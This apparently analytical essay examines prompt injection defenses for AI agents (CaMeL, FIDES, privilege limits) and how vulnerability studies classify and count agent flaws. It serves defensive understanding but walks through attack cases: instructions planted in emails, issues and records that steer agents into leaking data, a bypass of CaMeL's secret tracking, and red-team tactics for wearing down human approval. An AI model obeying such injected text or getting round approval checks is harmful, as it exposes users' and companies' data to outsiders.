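Their example of an action selector, from June 2025, is a customer-service chatbot that can send people to the settings page to change their password. Nine months later, Meta began rolling out an assistant that could reset passwords itself. A chatbot like the one in their example could not have given an account to a stranger, but it also could not have helped people locked out of their accounts.

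Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this kind of loss. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while those agents depend on current language models, so they design agents for narrower jobs. David C cites a similar rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Cline's agent would have had no more access than the stranger who opened the issue. Copilot would have lost access to the company's files after reading an outsider's email, even though an employee may need it to consult those files before replying.

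### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025 to keep more of an agent's usefulness. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, CaMeL combines two models with software that tracks data. Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay the invoice that a printing firm emailed this morning.

1. A privileged model reads the employee's request but not the email. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, extract the amount, and pay that amount to the firm.
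2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns a value, such as 400 dollars.
4. The interpreter labels the value with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from the value carries these restrictions too.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels. For example, it could refuse a payment if the account number came from an email and not from the company's list of suppliers.

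If the email contains an instruction to forward the employee's inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may be completely fooled. But the model has no tool for sending email, and the plan has no step for sending one, so the email can only affect the value that the model returns.

The ideas behind CaMeL are mostly older than LLMs. Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, but in the 1970s computer scientists were already studying how to label data and restrict where it could go. CaMeL's policy check plays the same role as Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate, which compared a payout account with the operator's list.

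*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated tasks such as banking. That result alone would be weak evidence, since Spotlighting also did very well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks before an adaptive attack defeated it. The better argument for CaMeL is that once the interpreter has set the plan, no wording in an email can add a step to it.

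Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL, and five of its ten designers were on their team. It would be useful for people without a stake in CaMeL to spend as much effort attacking it as Nasr and colleagues spent on the defenses they tested.

### What CaMeL does not stop

The plan doesn't protect the data that passes through it. If the printing firm's email gives the wrong amount, the agent may pay it, as a clerk might. A policy can only limit the payment or require approval. CaMeL also treats the employee's request as trusted, so an attacker's instruction can enter the plan if the employee copies it from a web page into the chat.

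More gaps appear when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection. A user asked the first agent to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The first agent got the records from a second agent, had a quarantined model summarize them, and put the summary in a message to a third agent that could send Slack messages and emails. One record contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the third treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it planned and sent an email to the outside address.

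Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off the policies to test whether the plans alone were enough, and a policy on recipients might have stopped this email. On a benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The rate fell to 0.0% when the agents sent trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. This separation, the telephone companies' remedy, can therefore be used between agents, even if nobody can apply it inside a model.

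In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a different gap in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program should not reveal whether a customer's balance is above a certain amount. CaMeL blocks an email that the program would send only if the balance is high. But the program can instead start with a variable set to "yes" and change it to "no" only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the variable never gets a secret label, and the program can send an email based on it that reveals the secret.

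Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. An attacker would have difficulty exploiting it, because they would first need to get such code into the plan, and the privileged model doesn't read the attacker's text. The problem matters more for whether CaMeL can offer a mathematical guarantee. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that untrusted data can't influence protected actions unless the program explicitly approves it. Only two of 1,296 attacks on its banking agent succeeded, both because the agent's plan had approved untrusted data. The proof holds, but a model still decides when to approve untrusted data.

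### The tasks an isolated agent cannot finish

CaMeL's protection makes it much less useful in the *SecureClaw* comparison, where it completed 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking, while SecureClaw completed 59. The gap of 31 percentage points is too large to be chance, but SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the test and had an interest in the result. Garby and colleagues, who also have a rival system, report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. A company that left the policies off would recover those tasks but lose the protection against corrupted data.

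CaMeL can also greatly reduce the performance of agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. An ordinary agent looks at the screen after each click and decides what to do next. The isolated planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for every pop-up and error in advance. Its programs contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. However, some smaller models improved by up to 19%.

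Some tasks are impossible under CaMeL's design, however good the planner is. For example, an employee might ask an agent to do whatever the building manager requests in an email. The necessary steps are in the email, which the planner isn't allowed to read because CaMeL works by preventing the agent from following instructions from outside sources. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that defences of this kind don't need to recognize an injection, but they do need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do. That requirement is a limitation because people often delegate a task to avoid specifying it.

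The attacks that remain possible are often closer to ordinary fraud. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent's plan already included a step to click such a notice, so the agent clicked the advertisement and ended up on the attacker's site. Many people would make the same mistake. However, the team also misled the model by changing an advertisement's pixels, which would not affect a person in the same way. Isolation therefore does not remove every weakness peculiar to models.

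### Labels in Microsoft's tools

Developers can already try some of these ideas. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* lists several related systems that label data, restrict tools by policy or isolate the planner. Microsoft's earlier repairs to Copilot had mostly closed individual routes by which data could leak. In May 2026, the company added a labelling system called FIDES to its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature.

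Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES on an agent much like Cline's. A stranger opens an issue that looks like a bug report but ends with instructions to post the project's secrets as a comment, along with a false claim that a maintainer has authorized the agent to read them. FIDES labels the issue as untrusted. The model may believe the claim and read the file of secrets, which FIDES labels as private. When the agent tries to post a public comment, FIDES finds private data in the agent's context and blocks the call. It would also block an attempt to change a file, because the agent has read untrusted text, and neither decision depends on the model noticing the attack.

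Labels can also record who may read something. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Priya sends Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, also emails Alex. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Once the agent has read both messages, only people who could read both may see what it writes: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore can't send Marco a reply without Alex's approval.

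This rule would stop the agent from leaking the sales figures, whether Marco had planted an instruction or the agent had made a mistake. It would also block a harmless reply about lunch if the agent had read Priya's message first. The software can track which messages were in the context but not which ones influenced the reply. Microsoft acknowledges the same problem in FIDES, where a single untrusted issue makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it.

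Asking the user to approve doubtful actions restores some of the lost function, but people may stop reading the requests, which is also a weakness of OpenAI's Safe Url. Labels should reduce the number of requests, because the software can allow actions that involve only public or only trusted data without asking.

The labels also have to be right. FIDES treats data as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label its source. Microsoft and GitHub also added labels to the software that connects agents to GitHub, and it marks material from private projects as trusted. If an employee copies a customer's email into a private project, that untrusted text could gain a trusted label. Peters-Gill and colleagues' third agent made a similar mistake when it treated a stranger's words as its user's.

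These tools are at an early stage. The version in GitHub's command-line agent is also experimental, and it doesn't yet cover every tool.

### The price compared with a human assistant

The measures that work best against prompt injection are familiar. Companies limited employees' privileges, divided sensitive jobs between two people and restricted access to documents long before they used LLMs. These measures also turn many injections into familiar problems, such as an inflated invoice or a dishonest CV. This is good evidence that companies don't need a new theory of security to protect an agent with a narrow job.

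But these measures contain the damage without removing the flaw. The quarantined model in CaMeL can still follow instructions in an email, but it is harmless because it has no tools. Isolation also limits what an agent can do, since the agent can no longer decide its next step from what it has just read, whereas a recruiter searching for a surname loses nothing when the database uses a parameterized query.

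A defender of the older view can reply that security often makes work less convenient for people as well as agents. But agents need restrictions that many human assistants do not. Many companies let an assistant read letters from strangers, consult confidential files and send replies, and they accept the risk because the assistant is very unlikely to mistake a letter for an order from the boss. Giving an agent the same three abilities creates Willison's lethal trifecta, so its designers have to remove one of them, restrict how the agent combines them, or ask a person to approve its actions.

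This loss of function may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their version of CaMeL tended to be smaller with more capable models, and was modest with the best ones. Better planners could complete many of the tasks that an isolated agent now fails because of poor planning, but not tasks like the building manager's email, where the agent has to take instructions from a source that the design forbids it to obey.

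## How recorded AI flaws are classified and counted

EchoLeak and the probable attack on Cline both depended on a model following instructions in a stranger's text, but individual incidents don't show how common such flaws are. The frequency test needs counts, and several groups have published them. Their results differ widely, partly because they classify flaws by different rules.

### Where official lists put prompt injection

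MITRE classifies prompt injection as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's directives. Its parent class, command injection, concerns "special elements" in a command, such as the quotation mark that ends a value in SQL. But MITRE writes that attackers can inject a prompt "in plain human language", which has no such element to neutralize.

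MITRE nevertheless rates sanitizing users' input as highly effective. That rating is right for its example with the CWE numbers, but not for the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. The page *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, in MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive techniques, lists no countermeasures. MITRE labels the page experimental, so it may just be unfinished.

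Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (April 2025) sorts failures by whether they affect security or safety, and by whether they are novel or existing. A failure is novel if it is unique to agents and nobody has observed it in other generative AI, so the baseline is the chatbot, not older software. Microsoft lists indirect prompt injection as an existing failure, although David C calls prompt injection a new class. Both can be right, because prompt injection affected chatbots before companies gave them many tools, and Microsoft's "existing" label is not evidence that the flaw is older than LLMs.

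Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) added seven categories after the company's red team spent a year attacking deployed agents. One is a plugin that carries instructions in ordinary language instead of malicious code. Microsoft considers this a new point of entry because agents had not previously read tool descriptions from outside registries. Another is an agent that falsely claims permissions when dealing with a second agent. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy, except that natural language causes the confusion.

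Microsoft's red team most consistently exploited weaknesses in human approval. Testers wore people down with requests or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Indirect prompt injection remained the most reliable way to get in. Microsoft describes these frequencies only as "high" and "very high", so they can't be converted into percentages.

The cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK put more emphasis on what AI shares with other IT systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and partners, 2026) states that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and tells organizations to protect them within their existing security frameworks. For example, it recommends aligning controls for agents with NIST's guidance on zero trust, an approach that trusts no user or device by default.

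The agencies treat prompt injection as a vulnerability that agents inherit from LLMs, and many of their other examples are also familiar. In one scenario, an insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to and nothing checks whether the insider is authorized to request this. The agencies present other risks as more specific to agents, including unintended shortcuts, errors that spread from one agent to another, and chains of decisions that nobody can reconstruct. Many of these can occur without an attacker.

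The UK's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote this guidance and also published David C's argument. The two positions are compatible, since a flaw can have a new cause and still belong in a company's ordinary security programme. But the agencies advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which suggests they doubt that existing controls are enough.

### Flaws in the servers that give models tools

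The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that provides a model with tools, such as a database search, and a description of what each one does.

For *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,899 open-source MCP servers, 343 from the protocol's official collection and the rest from elsewhere on GitHub. They report that 7.2% of the servers had general vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions meant to manipulate the model.

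Both percentages seem to come from far fewer than 1,899 servers. The general vulnerabilities were in 42 servers, which is 7.2% of about 580. The scanner for tool poisoning ran successfully on only 73 servers, so 5.5% is four servers, and it identified only potential poisoning. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. Four servers are too few to establish Hasan and colleagues' claim that tool poisoning is more prevalent than exposed credentials, the most common general flaw at 3.6%.

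Hasan and colleagues also found eight patterns of vulnerability, "only three overlapping with traditional software vulnerabilities". All eight correspond to general software weaknesses in the CWE, but the other five were not on the published lists the team used for comparison, which covered the most common flaws in Python packages, JavaScript packages and scripts that configure servers. Missing access control is one of those five, although it is one of the oldest faults in software. The team found the patterns with SonarQube, a code scanner that looks for known kinds of mistake, so the method could not have discovered a new kind.

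Some of the flaws may have had little to do with MCP. Only five servers had more than five vulnerabilities, and all five belonged to products that had added MCP to other functions. In these servers, 85% of the vulnerabilities were in configuration files.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, analysed 67,057 servers from six registries. Their scanner identified 833 vulnerable servers and 18 with suspicious descriptions, a ratio of about 46 to 1. The smaller study by Hasan and colleagues found ordinary flaws and poisoned descriptions at nearly equal rates.

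The two counts also differ in that vulnerable servers contain programmers' mistakes, while poisoned descriptions are attacks that someone has already prepared. Even if attackers have planted few such descriptions, models may still be vulnerable to them. Li and Gao warn that the applications running the models carry out the resulting operations without independent verification. That weakness is in the application, so no count of faulty servers includes it.

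*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested running servers instead of published code, which is useful because a company may change the code before deploying it. The study confirmed 640 servers on the public internet and fully tested 414 of them. GitHub advisories now cover 68 of the vulnerabilities it found. One server can have several flaws, so dividing 68 by 414 does not give the share of servers that were vulnerable.

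The share of servers with a flaw also doesn't measure how many users are at risk, because these studies count a flaw in a server that nobody runs the same as one in a server that thousands of companies use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 MCP projects as low-value or abandoned.

### OpenClaw, counted five ways

OpenClaw is the agent that Cline's unauthorized release installed. It runs on the user's computer, takes messages from services such as Slack and Telegram, and can execute commands. Researchers have examined it unusually closely since it became popular in January 2026.

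The total depends first on what counts as a flaw. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way to classify agents, gives two totals for the five months after OpenClaw became popular, one for CVE records and one for advisories in public trackers. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines a larger set of advisories. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) looks at what users and developers reported on Reddit and GitHub.

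| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| *ASTELD* | Published CVE records | More than 10 |
| *ASTELD* | Advisories in public trackers | More than 100 |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | Advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 | 470 |
| Microsoft | Vulnerabilities that one audit found soon after launch | 512 |
| Akhond and colleagues | Weaknesses described in Reddit posts and GitHub issues | 521 |

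Suwansathit and colleagues sorted their 470 advisories by the part of the system that contained the flaw. The gateway, which passes messages between OpenClaw's components, had 121, the connections to messaging services had 119, and the software that decides which commands may run had 77. Only 11 (2.3%) concerned the model's context, although Suwansathit and colleagues call the corruption of that context "the defining characteristic" of attacks on agents and say it has no equivalent in older accounts of intrusions.

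Many of the others describe very old mistakes. For example, an operator could tell OpenClaw to accept orders only from a colleague, alice, on the chat service Nextcloud Talk. OpenClaw accepted a match with either the sender's permanent ID or the display name, which anyone can change, so a stranger who renamed himself alice could give the agent orders. ServiceNow's software had similarly accepted an email address as proof of identity.

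Thirteen of the advisories record this same mistake of treating a changeable name as an identity. Developers repeated it because each messaging service had its own code. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function would have prevented all 13. Counting advisories therefore gives more weight to mistakes that developers copied or repeated. A model's tendency to follow text in its context might produce a single advisory, or none, even if it affects every message the agent reads.

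The 2.3% also measures only where the flaws were, so it doesn't show which attacks needed the model. For example, Suwansathit and colleagues place in the gateway a flaw that let a tool call name any web address. OpenClaw would connect to that address and send its access token there. Failing to check the address is an old kind of fault, but the model makes the tool call, so an attacker could try to trigger it by planting instructions in something the model reads. If that worked, the attack would depend on both the old flaw and the model, but the count would record only the gateway.

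Akhond and colleagues used a different unit, the CWE label. They chose 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues that described security concerns, and gave each one as many labels as its evidence supported. Of the 521 labels, 35.3% were for access problems, 18.4% for exposed data and 16.7% for injection. The injection figure isn't comparable to the 2.3% because it isn't the share of prompt injections. The most frequent label in that group was improper input validation, a general weakness that is also common in ordinary software.

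Injection reports from users on Reddit emphasized prompt injection, while those from developers on GitHub more often described faulty validation. Users may be repeating what they have read about agents, and developers may be filing the problems they know how to fix. One Reddit user warned that a malicious email "could" steal data or run commands, and Akhond and colleagues counted warnings like this along with reports of specific faults. They say a label means that a report contains evidence of a weakness, not that they confirmed anyone could exploit it.

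They then compared their groups with the categories of the AI Vulnerability Database, which classifies failures of AI systems. The injection group matched three of these categories: bypassing a model, poisoning the material it takes in, and ordinary software vulnerabilities. An analyst using the AI scheme would see more that seemed new in these reports than one using only the CWE, who would see mostly familiar names.

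### One hundred advisories under different rules

An invented set of 100 advisories shows how much the rule matters.

| Kind of flaw | Number | A real case of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw, reachable without the model | 60 | McHire's password |
| Ordinary flaw, reached through injected text | 25 | EchoLeak |
| No flaw except that the model obeyed | 15 | ServiceNow's agents following text in a data field |

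An analyst who sorts by point of entry counts an advisory as new if the attacker got in through text that a model followed. That covers the 25 advisories that also involve an ordinary flaw and the 15 that don't, so 40% count as new. An analyst who sorts by cause, and blames an ordinary flaw wherever there is one, counts only 15% as new.

The second rule classifies the 25 mixed cases arbitrarily. EchoLeak, for example, needed both older web flaws and a model that followed the attacker's instructions. If a cause is anything whose removal would have stopped the attack, then ordinary flaws were a cause of 85 advisories and the model's following of such instructions was a cause of 40. These add up to 125 because 25 advisories have both causes. A journalist could therefore truthfully report either that 85% of AI vulnerabilities involve ordinary flaws or that 40% exploit the model.

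The better rule depends on what someone has to decide. A developer who wants to know how many of these attacks conventional repairs would stop needs the count of 85, while a company deciding whether an agent should read strangers' email needs the count of 40, because those attacks become possible when it does.

Meta's missing check doesn't fit well into any of the three groups. The attackers didn't inject anything, but they could apparently reach the flaw only through the assistant. The flaw would count as new if the rule were based on the point of entry, but not if the rule required injected text.

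Counting each repeated mistake only once would change the result again. Suppose the 60 ordinary advisories came from 20 distinct errors (13 of OpenClaw's came from one), the 25 mixed advisories came from 25 errors, and the remaining 15 all came from the model's failure to separate instructions from data. Only one of the 46 causes, or about 2%, would then be new, though it could still be the hardest to repair.

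### Flaws that never become records

A CVE record normally identifies a product and the versions affected. The newest of the 19 prompt injection records that GCVE lists concerns Amazon's set of tools for agents. Before version 0.8.0, a prompt injection could bypass the consent step required before running a shell command. Amazon could fix this because the consent step is ordinary code. A model's general tendency to obey what it reads has no equivalent version number, so it is harder to record as a vulnerability.

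Even flaws with an obvious fix often lack a CVE number. *ASTELD*'s totals for OpenClaw suggest roughly one CVE record for every ten advisories, so a study that searched only CVE records would miss most of OpenClaw's reported flaws. A search limited to CWE-1427 would miss still more, including EchoLeak, which Microsoft labelled as a general injection flaw.

Vendors also decide what counts as a vulnerability. When ServiceNow's agents followed instructions in a data field, for example, the company described the behavior as intentional. Suppose vendors publish 90% of the 60 ordinary flaws in the invented set, 80% of the 25 mixed ones, and only 20% of the 15 in which the model simply followed instructions. The public record would then hold 54 + 20 + 3 = 77 advisories. The share of flaws that are new by cause would fall from 15% to about 4%, and the share new by point of entry would fall from 40%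 to 30%.

This bias makes the low figure for OpenClaw weaker evidence for the familiar view, but the bias would have to be enormous for the figure to count against that view. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 11 flaws in the model's context and 459 others, so another 448 context flaws would have to be missing from the record for the two groups to be equal. The mixed cases are a more serious problem for the familiar view, because nobody has published how many of the 459 other advisories describe flaws that an attacker could reach only through the model.

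Some biases work in the opposite direction. For example, security companies have a commercial interest in publicizing prompt injections. Attention also inflates totals. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks, before it had a mature process for handling reports, so its 470 advisories may partly reflect how many people were looking for flaws. Attention seems to affect the share of advisories in a category less than the total. Between the February and April snapshots, the number of advisories rose from 190 to 470, while the share that concerned the model's context went from 2.6% to 2.3%.

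Few of the counts come with a useful total to compare them against. *ASTELD* reports that about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw were reachable from the internet, and that more than 15,000 of them, about 3%, were open to known methods of running an attacker's code. Researchers can estimate this share by scanning the internet for exposed machines, but to find out whether an agent would obey a malicious email, someone has to send it one.

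Counts of malicious material have a similar limitation. Microsoft cites 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace, but these included ordinary password-stealing programs disguised as trading bots. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one plugin that combined old and new methods. It claimed to provide Yahoo Finance data, and its instructions required the user to install a utility first. The agent would pass this on as genuine advice, and a user who trusted the agent would install malware. To work, the attack had to deceive first the model and then the user.

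Calculating how likely an agent in ordinary use is to suffer an injection attack requires knowing how many emails and web pages contain injected instructions, how many agents read them, and how often the agents follow the instructions. Neither the 336 plugins nor Li and Gao's 18 suspicious descriptions provide these numbers.
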